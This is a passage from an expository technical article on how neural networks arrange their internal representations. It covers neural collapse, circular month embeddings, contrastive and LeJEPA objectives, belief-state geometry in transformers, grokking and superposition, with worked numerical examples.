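A real network needs weights to move an activation, and how large they must be could depend on the data. For example, separating two similar photographs with different labels might require large weights. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that under certain conditions this need for large weights disappears as the network gets deeper. A ResNet, like a transformer, consists of blocks that each add their output to a running vector.

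A one-dimensional example shows why deeper networks can move activations with a smaller weight-decay penalty. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by e² ≈ 7.39, and each block multiplies it by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight. A single block needs x = 6.39, which gives a penalty of x² ≈ 40.8. Ten blocks need x = 0.221 each, for a total penalty of 0.49, and with a hundred blocks the total is only 0.041. The proof extends this idea to many dimensions by constructing a network in which successive groups of blocks each move one training example along a smooth path to its place in the simplex frame. As the number of blocks L grows, the total penalty shrinks roughly as 1/L, so in the limit the network can place its activations as freely as in the unconstrained features model.

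The proof covers ResNets and transformers with LayerNorm, trained with weight decay on cross-entropy or squared error. It requires balanced classes and identical labels for identical inputs. If each block's feedforward part has one weight matrix, the weight decay can stay constant as the network gets deeper. Standard transformer blocks have two, so the weight decay in all but the last layer has to weaken. With two matrices, each block in the example multiplies by 1 + x² instead of 1 + x, so x has to be about √(2/L), and the sum of the squared weights no longer shrinks with depth. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which constant weight decay rules out collapse in such networks.

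The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, but only for networks at the global minimum of the loss. The theorem does not show that training reaches this minimum, and a trained network is unlikely to move its examples one at a time. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on two image datasets and one set of film reviews, and the collapse measures generally improved with depth. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem's guarantee is loose at these depths.

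Ordinary language-model training doesn't meet the condition on labels, because the same text can continue in many ways. Súkeník and colleagues don't expect neural collapse in general under such training, but they do expect it when a transformer classifies texts, for example as spam or not spam.

### Why months form a circle

Class labels don't record which classes are alike. Text does, because related words tend to appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what this implies for word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector. These models learn only from how often pairs of words appear close together. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j share a short window of text, the relevant matrix is

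Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Two words that co-occur as often as chance predicts have an entry of 0 in the matrix M, and two that co-occur 1.5 times as often have an entry of 0.4. Earlier work had shown that training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate their entry in M. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers that multiplying by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

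Now suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February co-occur as often as June and July. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix for the months is then the row above it, shifted by one place and wrapped around at the end. Such a matrix is called circulant. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and let c(d) be the entry for months d apart. Multiplying the matrix by the list cos 0°, cos 30°, cos 60° and so on gives, in row k,

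Σ c(d) cos(30°(k + d)) = [Σ c(d) cos(30°d)] × cos(30°k).

The sine terms cancel because c(d) is the same forwards and backwards in time. The result is the original list times a constant, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is another, with the same eigenvalue. Month k therefore has coordinates proportional to (cos 30°k, sin 30°k), which puts it at 30k degrees on a circle, as in the earlier example.

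The remaining eigenvectors are waves that complete two or more cycles a year. Suppose c(d) starts at 1 and halves with every month of separation. The eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles are then 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. The first pair of coordinates traces a circle of radius 0.57, and the second pair traces a circle of radius 0.41 on which January and July coincide. The months lie on one closed curve that winds through all these dimensions. A plot of the top two directions shows a circle, and adding a third bends it into a saddle shape.

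Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested both the assumption and the prediction by counting months in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after separating the month of May from the verb "may". The interval between months alone explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The months' first four coordinates matched the predicted ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

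Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in language models, but their proof covers only word embeddings. A language model's activation vector for "May" depends on the surrounding text. When a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the circle of months became more regular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

### Why years form a curve

Years don't wrap around, so their co-occurrence matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved the case in which co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval between two years, as it roughly does in Wikipedia. The coordinates are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The largest separates early years from late ones and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends, so together they trace an open arch.

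The arch bends because co-occurrence levels off as the interval between years grows. If inner products match the co-occurrence matrix, the squared distance between the points for two years separated by an interval Δ is 2(1 − exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ sets how fast co-occurrence fades. With σ = 50, years that are 50, 100 and 200 years apart have squared distances of 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The points can't lie on a straight line, because doubling the interval would then quadruple the squared distance.

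A linear probe can still recover the year from this curve by adding up waves to approximate a straight line. Its squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves it uses. Being able to decode dates with a linear probe is therefore not evidence that a model stores them along a straight direction.

The same reasoning extends to two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues computed the waves to expect if the co-occurrence of two US states depended only on the distance between their centres. They found similar slow variation across the map in word embeddings and language models.

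### Why the circle survives when months never co-occur

The months form a circle even without counts of how often they appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed all of these counts from a Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words, which has the same effect as deleting every sentence that mentions two months. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates, and the months other than May still formed a circle in the correct order.

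This happens because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word i a peak time tᵢ and letting its frequency at time t be P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero. The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the interval between their peaks, so the matrix for all the seasonal words is circulant, and the months are a small part of it. Its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, N, but the deletion changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so it barely affects the leading eigenvectors when N is large.

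The argument works only if the embedding has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has words. With as many coordinates as words, the inner products could reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the deleted ones. A smaller embedding has to keep the patterns that many words share. As a check, Karkada and colleagues combined the months with a small set of strongly seasonal words, which was enough to recover the order of the months. Combining the months with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not enough.

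### Other symmetries

Shifting the calendar by a month is a symmetry, a change that leaves the statistics the same. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other sets of symmetries, provided that, for any two words in the family, some symmetry in the set turns one into the other. The waves then generalise to functions called matrix elements of irreducible representations. For rotations of a sphere, these are spherical harmonics, the natural vibration patterns of a spherical surface.

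One test of the theory used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Music theorists describe two operations on these chords: transposition, which shifts all the notes by the same amount, and inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. If neither operation changed how often chords occur together, the theory would place the major chords and the minor chords on two interleaved circles. A version of the co-occurrence matrix made symmetric under both operations explained 82% of the variation in the real one, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. In the leading plane, the chords followed the order of the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and their positions matched the predicted ones with an average cosine of 0.98.

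The evidence for a sphere is weaker. Storan and colleagues looked for the positions of stars and constellations in the word statistics of astronomy books, and found an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, against 0.22 for shuffled ones. But they had chosen four of 24 books because co-occurrence in them already tracked position in the sky. The result shows that some texts contain enough information to produce a sphere, but not that astronomy writing generally does. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no relationship to position in the sky. Most families of words have no obvious symmetry, and the theory makes no prediction about them.

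### Alignment and uniformity

Self-supervised training uses neither labels nor word counts. In contrastive learning, a common form of it for images, the network receives two random crops of the same photograph, called a positive pair, along with crops of other photographs. It scales every activation vector f(x) to length 1, so all of them lie on a sphere. For a positive pair x and y, the loss is

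−ln [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σ exp(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ)) ],

where the xᵢ are the other crops and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. It falls when the two crops move together and when the others move away.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of other crops grows, this loss (minus a constant) approaches the sum of two terms. The first is lowest when positive pairs coincide exactly (alignment). The second is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over the whole sphere (uniformity), provided the network can spread them that way.

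Wang and Isola measure uniformity as the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs, where t is a positive constant and lower values mean a more uniform spread. The average squared distance would not distinguish points spread evenly around a unit circle from points split equally between its top and bottom, because it is 2 in both cases. With t = 2, their measure gives −1.57 for the even spread and −0.69 for the two clumps.

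Perfect alignment and perfect uniformity can't both hold on a finite set of photographs. If all crops of a photograph share one point, a thousand photographs occupy only a thousand points, which can't cover a sphere evenly.

Even if both held, the loss would leave the positions of different photographs largely undetermined. If no crop could come from two different photographs, any rearrangement that kept each photograph's crops together and the overall spread even would have the same loss, including one that scattered the cats among the trucks. So if similar photographs end up close together, it must be because their crops overlap in content or because the network tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. The limiting loss favours an even spread rather than clusters separated by gaps.

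### The case for an isotropic Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, asked which distribution of activations would be most useful for tasks that are not known in advance. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. In many dimensions this is close to Wang and Isola's sphere, because nearly all the cloud's points lie at about the same distance from its centre.

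Part of Balestriero and LeCun's case concerns linear probes that predict a number from an activation vector. Random noise in the training examples makes the probe's weights uncertain, and the variance of the weight along each axis of the cloud is inversely proportional to the cloud's variance along that axis. The cloud of cat and truck photographs has variances of 4.5 and 0.5 along its two axes, so the total variance of the weights is proportional to 1/4.5 + 1/0.5 = 2.22. If the cloud had the same total variance but 2.5 along each axis, this figure would be 0.8. Balestriero and LeCun also show that when the probe is trained with a penalty on its weights, there is always some task on which an uneven cloud gives a more biased probe than an even one.

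A cloud of points can have equal spread in every direction without being Gaussian. A further argument for the Gaussian is based on predictions that average the labels of nearby points. Where the density is uneven, most neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. Among clouds with a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian gives the smallest overall bias of this kind.

The resulting method, LeJEPA, trains a network to produce similar activation vectors for different views of an image. A second term in the loss pushes the distribution of the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian by projecting them onto many random directions and comparing the distribution along each direction with a one-dimensional Gaussian. If the vectors reached this target, they would form a single cloud without separate clusters, though different classes could still occupy different parts of it.

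*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) points out that the argument for equal spread holds only in the worst case over all possible tasks. In the photograph example, a probe that separates cats from trucks needs only the long direction of the uneven cloud, where the variance of its weight is proportional to 1/4.5 = 0.22, compared with 1/2.5 = 0.4 in the even cloud. If useful tasks mostly depend on a few directions, an uneven cloud can be better.

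They also found that the projection test is weak. They confined batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions to fewer dimensions and optimised them to pass. The test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. It improved with larger batches but not with more projections. In trained LeJEPA networks, the participation ratio was far below the number of coordinates.

A stricter test would not resolve the conflict they identify between the two terms of the loss. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of image i have length ρᵢ, the term that pulls views together is proportional to Σ ρᵢ²Dᵢ, where Dᵢ measures how much the views disagree in direction. If two images have disagreements of 1 and 3, and the squared lengths 1 and 4 are to be divided between them, the sum is 4·1 + 1·3 = 7 when the image with more disagreement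 gets the shorter vector, and 1·1 + 4·3 = 13 when it gets the longer one. This term therefore favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images, which tend to lie between classes, so length depends on direction.

Das and Chaudhari, who were proposing a competing method, tested this on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. A linear probe on standard LeJEPA activations reached 78.9% accuracy, averaged over three runs, as were the other results. Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly raised this to 80.0%, and dropping the requirement that length and direction be independent raised it to 81.0%. These results suggest that avoiding a degenerate cloud is useful but an exact Gaussian is not necessary.

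### Similarity lost and similarity derived

Suppose a network learns to sort photographs of calendar pages into twelve months, with equally many examples of each. If it collapses fully, every pair of different months has a cosine of −1/11, so the arrangement doesn't reflect the order of the calendar. The word embedding does reflect that order, because its months lie on the circle derived from word statistics, where January has a cosine of 0.87 with February and −1 with July.

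The two results are closely related mathematically. If every pair of months co-occurred equally often, all the waves would have the same eigenvalue, and the centred month vectors would form a simplex frame. The word-embedding calculation therefore gives a simplex frame when the training signal is the same for every pair, as it is for labels with one correct answer. The circle appears because January co-occurs with February and with July at different rates in text.

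Next-token prediction is closer to the word-embedding case, since different texts have partly overlapping sets of likely continuations. The photographs used to train a classifier also resemble each other to different degrees, even though their labels don't. The collapse theorems describe only the optimum, so they don't establish whether a classifier groups similar classes together earlier in training.

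## Experiments on small networks with known data structure

Researchers train small networks on synthetic data to study what happens before training reaches an optimum, or under objectives that no theorem covers. Because they wrote the rule that generates the data, they know which inputs are alike and in what respect. They can therefore predict what the latent space should look like if the network learns the rule, and compare the actual activations with that prediction.

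Experiments on small networks with known data structure can't show that a large network trained on natural text or photographs arranges its representations in the same way, because natural data contain many overlapping structures that nobody has written down, and large networks train differently.

### Colours and shapes

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) uses a toy language to test whether a network groups similar classes together before it spreads all classes evenly. Each input consists of a unique ID number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The network has to predict one of eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. There are 800 inputs, 100 per label.

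Every colour and shape comes in three variants, so "dark red" and "light red" are unrelated tokens to the network, and the plain word "red" never appears in its input. The labels "red circle" and "red square" are likewise two separate outputs out of eight. Each input has a single correct continuation, so inputs with different labels share no next tokens that could make their representations similar.

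Zhao and colleagues made two reference tables with an entry for every pair of inputs. The semantic table counts shared attributes: 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square. The label-only table has a 1 for pairs with the same label and a 0 for all others, which is the pattern of a simplex frame. During training, they computed the inner products of the last-layer activations for all pairs and correlated them with each table.

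After 30 passes through the data, the inner products of the largest network (8 layers, 64 coordinates) followed the semantic table. In some networks, the early correlation with this table was close to 1. After 10,000 passes, the differences between pairs that shared one attribute and pairs that shared none had faded, and the activations had moved towards the label-only frame.

The correlation with the semantic table is hard to interpret because the two tables resemble each other. Inputs with the same label have the highest value in both, and with eight equally common labels the tables have a correlation of 0.71. A fully collapsed network would therefore score 0.71 on the semantic measure. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. Early in training, the pairs that shared an attribute were more similar than the rest, and this difference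 shrank later, so the labels alone do not explain the early clusters.

A shortage of dimensions does not seem to explain the early phase, because the wider networks matched the semantic table best early on even though they had plenty of room for the frame. After centring, a frame of eight labels needs seven dimensions, while the semantic arrangement needs only four, one to separate the two colours and three for a tetrahedron of shapes. The wider networks also came closest to the frame at the end.

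### Why shared attributes come first

The same sequence appeared in a much simpler model without attention. This model gives every token a vector, adds up the vectors of an input's tokens, scales the sum to length 1 and passes it to a linear classifier. The first training step pushes each input towards the classifier weights for its label. Only one input pushes the vector for an ID number, but every red input pushes the vector for "red", so that vector moves much further and shifts all the red inputs with it.

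Zhao and colleagues calculated this first step under simplifying assumptions about the starting point, with one token for each attribute. With five inputs per label, a red circle moves 11 units along the weights for "red circle", 5 units along those for each of the four labels that share its colour or shape, and not at all along those for the other three labels. Red circles and red squares therefore start moving in similar directions, although nothing in the loss rewards this similarity.

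The ID numbers make the later collapse possible because they give each input its own adjustable vector, so training can eventually place each input anywhere, as in the unconstrained features model. Zhao and colleagues proved that the global minimum is then the label-only frame, but only if the architecture includes the scaling to length 1. Without that scaling, the semantic arrangement survives to the end of training.

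They also tried two languages closer to real ones. One has subject-verb-object sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb determine the class of the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others. The semantic arrangement again appeared early and weakened later, but some similarity between labels remained, probably because of the unequal frequencies. The other language has nested phrases, and a word's position in the tree determines whether it controls the answer. Here the semantic phase peaked later, and faint clusters were still visible after 10,000 passes.

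In the nested language, networks with 8 or 16 coordinates kept more of the semantic arrangement than wider ones, and depth mattered less than width. A frame for the language's 16 labels needs 15 dimensions, so a network with 8 coordinates can't form one. Limited width can therefore preserve semantic clusters, though it isn't needed to create them.

All these networks trained on the same data thousands of times and predicted only the last token of each sequence. Language models usually train on a stream of mostly new text and predict every token, so they may never reach the later phase. Zhao and colleagues leave this question open.

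### Beliefs about a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies data whose structure can only be inferred, unlike the colour language, where the relevant attributes are present in the input. The data come from hidden Markov processes, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on those moves. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state.

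One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that belongs to the resulting state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and then sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Updating it for the next token takes three steps:

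- Allow for a possible move. The probability of the first state becomes 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and each of the others becomes 0.11375.
- If the next token is a B, multiply each probability by that state's chance of emitting a B. This gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085.
- Divide by the total, 0.1632, which gives a new belief of (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

If the B had been a second A, the belief would have been (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled towards one corner. Repeated updates create copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

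Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They then used least squares to fit a linear map from the last layer's activations to the beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of input sequences held out from the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the newly fitted map sent all activations to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training, so it isn't a product of the architecture or the fitting procedure alone.

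Mess3 can't distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only next-token probabilities, because its belief state is a linear function of those probabilities. A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but an observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

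This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. A linear map recovered all of them from the activations of all layers combined, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

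Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task without a linear arrangement, so good prediction doesn't require one. In experiments, training produced a linear arrangement anyway, which theory alone would not have predicted. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, which pass a running state from one token to the next, also have this arrangement.

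### Several hidden processes at once

The number of hidden states grows quickly when several processes run side by side. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief about them varies in 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs contain the same information in only 10 dimensions, two for each process.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a factored or a joint representation. They combined the outputs of five processes into a single token out of 432, so the token's identity didn't reveal its five parts. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the network's activations fell to about 10, whereas a full joint belief would have needed 135. Larger networks with 480 coordinates, enough for the full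 joint belief, gave similar results.

When the processes were slightly dependent, keeping a separate belief about each one was no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still began with separate beliefs and expanded into more dimensions only later. As in the colour language, they first organised their representations by the parts of the data, then gradually moved away from this during training because a different arrangement gave lower loss. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two agents that react to each other, and reports separable linear representations of both agents' beliefs.

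*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested larger networks. The researchers gave six public language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. After thousands of letters, the models predicted well, and linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered them more accurately than the exact next-token probabilities could explain.

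High probe scores are weaker evidence here than they seem, because probes could still recover much of the corresponding belief when the models read sequences with almost no long-range structure. The theory correctly predicted only the differences between such scores. A more direct test replaced the belief at the last ten positions of the prompt with another one. In the last third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. However, part of every belief determines the next-token probabilities, and this part could account for the effect.

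The models in this study were trained on natural text, but the prompts were still synthetic. It remains unclear which hidden states, if any, such models track when they process ordinary prose. A realistic process would have far more states than a residual stream has coordinates, so a model would have to compress any belief about it.

### Addition on a circle and delayed generalisation

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, so with twelve numbers, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can memorize the training examples as a lookup table, but the table doesn't help with new pairs. Placing the numbers on a circle does help, because the network can then add numbers by adding their angles. If the number k is at an angle of 30k degrees, 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

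The network can do this with only multiplication and addition, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and the sine of a sum has a similar formula. It can score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which is highest for the correct answer. One circle separates the answers poorly when there are many numbers. With 113 numbers, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. On a second circle, where consecutive numbers are 40 places apart, those same neighbours are 127 degrees from the correct answer and score −0.61, so adding the scores from several circles singles out the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whom Goodfire cites for circular representations of numbers, found this method in a small transformer.

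Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking: they fit all their training examples early but answer new ones correctly only much later. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, attribute the delay to the slow fall of within-class variance. Their argument starts from a bound on the error rate for new examples. For two equally common classes with the same spread, it is

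error ≤ V / (V + m²),

where V is the within-class variance over all possible examples and m is the distance from each class mean to the boundary between the classes. If new cat and truck photographs had the same variance as the four in the earlier example, V would be 0.5 and m² would be 4.5, so the error would be at most 10%. Reducing V to 0.05 would lower the bound to about 1%.

Training uses only the training examples, but Sakamoto and Sato show that the gap between their variance and V shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. They also prove, for a restricted type of network with weight decay, that fitting the labels and shrinking the variance can take very different amounts of time. The time they guarantee for shrinking the variance is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, while the time for fitting the labels doesn't depend on it.

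Their main experiment used handwritten digits instead of modular addition. They enlarged the initial weights eightfold, which earlier work had done to produce grokking on this dataset. The network soon separated its training digits, but the activations of new digits were still widely scattered. At every strength of weight decay they tried, the variance of the training activations fell at about the same time as accuracy on new digits rose, and stronger weight decay made both happen earlier.

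The account would also fit the clock. The twelve pairs of numbers with a given sum all belong to one class, and a network that adds angles maps them to one point, whether or not they were in the training set. But the timing doesn't prove that falling variance causes the improvement, since weight decay could cause both. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a network with a large V can still classify well. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of grokking in *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*.

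### Packing more features than dimensions

A network may need to represent more properties, or features, than its layers have coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by training a small autoencoder that multiplies a list of features x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector, then rebuilds the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When most features were active at once, the network represented the most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it represented more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. For example, the directions of five features in two dimensions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

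The pentagon works because the ReLU removes small errors. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each feature's vector has a squared length of 1.447, the bias b is −0.447, and one feature is active with a value of 1. That feature's output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The outputs for its two neighbours are 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and those for the other two are negative before the ReLU and zero after it, so the reconstruction is exact.

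The pentagon arrangement fails when two features that aren't neighbours are active together. The network then outputs zero for both of them and 0.447 for the feature between them, which is absent. The arrangement is therefore good only if non-neighbouring features are rarely active together.

Features in real data are often correlated, which changes the best way to arrange them. Suppose a network has only one coordinate for two features. If they point in opposite directions with length 1, the network rebuilds either one perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both occur, they cancel and the total squared error is 2. If they point the same way with length 0.71, the network rebuilds the pair perfectly, but a single feature comes out as half of each, with an error of 0.5. Pointing the same way gives a lower average error when both features occur in more than a fifth of the cases where at least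 one does.

When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can therefore help rather than cause errors, and features that occur together tend to get similar directions. Goodfire cites Prieto and colleagues (2026), alongside Karkada and colleagues, to explain why models arrange the months in a loop. In a plot, a regular polygon of unrelated features can look much like the loop of months, but only the loop has a meaningful order.

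### Anchoring one colour

A researcher can try to impose an arrangement on the latent space instead of just observing the one that training produces. The blog post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an attempt with a small autoencoder for colours. The autoencoder takes the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour as input, and its bottleneck has four coordinates. An extra penalty pulls red towards a fixed point in the latent space. The labels for this penalty are deliberately unreliable. Pure red gets the label "red" only half the time, and similar colours sometimes get it too.

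At the end of training, red was where the penalty had pulled it, and the other pure hues lay around a circle in colour-wheel order. Primary and secondary colours were evenly spaced, though only red had a fixed position. The post presents this as evidence that anchoring one concept can influence the arrangement of the others.

Other penalties explain much of the circle, however. One pushed vivid colours into a plane, another pushed all vectors towards length 1, and a third pushed different colours apart. Vectors of length 1 in a plane lie on a circle. The order of the colours around the circle isn't surprising, since the pure hues already form a closed loop in the input, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. A network that maps similar colours to similar points would tend to preserve that loop.

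The anchor most clearly helps by fixing the orientation of the circle. Without it, any rotation of the colour wheel would satisfy the other penalties equally well. It doesn't rule out a mirror image, in which green and blue swap sides. Knowing in advance where red will be could still be useful, because researchers wouldn't have to search for it after training. But three numbers fully describe a colour, and the network has only a few hundred weights. Nobody has a comparable description of the right arrangement for a concept such as deception in a language model, and reliable labels are much harder to obtain.

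## Measurements of trained image classifiers

Researchers compare an image classifier's activations with its training labels, with finer labels that the network never received, and with the predictions of neural collapse theory, because nobody knows in advance how the classifier should arrange photographs.

### The 480 networks behind neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks for their 2020 paper on neural collapse. Their seven datasets ranged from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. They used three architectures: ResNet, VGG (a plain stack of layers) and DenseNet (in which layers also receive the outputs of many earlier layers). They trained each architecture on each dataset many times, mostly varying only the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. From each combination they kept the network with the best final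 test accuracy, so the published measurements describe 21 networks.

The conditions suited collapse. Every class had the same number of images, the researchers did not add randomly altered copies of images, and training went through the data 300 or 350 times. They took these measurements along the way:

- the standard deviation of the class means' lengths, divided by the average length;
- the standard deviation of the cosines between class means, and the average gap between each cosine and −1/(K−1);
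- the squared distance between the table of class means and the table of classifier weights, after scaling both to the same overall size;
- the share of test images for which the network's answer differed from the class with the nearest mean.

All of these measurements fell during training, and generally kept falling after the network had labelled nearly every training image correctly. The spread of the cosines matters because their average alone can't reveal a simplex frame. The last two measurements add less independent evidence than they seem to. Papyan and colleagues proved that once the activations have fully collapsed to a simplex frame, the classifier with the lowest squared error has weights along the class means and picks the nearest mean. The same holds for the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin.

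They measured spread within classes as the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ divided by the number of classes. Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and the plus sign marks an inverse restricted to directions in which the means differ. For the cat and truck photographs, the means differ only along the diagonal (1, 1), and the two cats differ only along (1, −1). The measure is therefore zero, although the cats are 1.41 apart and the ordinary variance ratio is 0.11. A value near zero means that activations within a class vary little in the directions that separate the classes, but they could still vary in other directions.

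Papyan and colleagues also argued that collapse brings benefits. Between the point where training error vanished and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. It fell for one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and for two of the three ImageNet networks, one of which dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. The networks also generally became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. But these results compare earlier and later stages of the same training runs, so they can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of longer training.

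### Training images and new images

Most of these measurements used training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether new images collapse too, and distinguished two possibilities. In strong test collapse, every new image ends up at the point for its correct class (strictly, the most probable class given the image). In weak test collapse, every new image ends up at one of the K points, but possibly the wrong one.

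Their definition requires collapse at every training set size. This makes strong test collapse unrealistic, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, for example if an engineer adds a layer that outputs only the network's decision.

Neither kind occurred in their experiments. They trained versions of the same three architectures on five datasets and measured the ordinary ratio of within-class to between-class variance, which counts variation in every direction. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ratio approached zero on training images but levelled off well above zero on test images. The test ratio did not become negligible for any combination of dataset and architecture. Even the training ratio sometimes stayed clearly above zero on CIFAR-10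 and two other datasets.

The amount of data affected the two ratios in opposite ways. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of test images shrank and the spread of training images grew. They stopped training once the loss reached a fixed low value, and expected that with further training the spread of training images would vanish for every training set size.

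Galanti and colleagues (2021) had earlier concluded that collapse extends to new images and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this work doesn't show collapse as training continues on a fixed number of images. They disagree partly about what "collapse" means. New images form clusters that get tighter with more training data, but longer training doesn't shrink them to points.

Collapse can also discard information that a later task needs. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and its activations collapse completely, even on new images. Every image then maps to one of two points, so no classifier that uses only these activations can exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes.

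Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet to separate four classes of animals from four classes of vehicles, then retrained saved checkpoints to distinguish all eight classes. Checkpoints with more collapse on the first task reached lower accuracy on the second, and a smaller network trained on odd and even digits showed the same pattern. These results count against the idea that more collapse always means better representations. However, the more collapsed checkpoints had also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't prove that collapse itself lowered the accuracy.

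### Ten classes inside five

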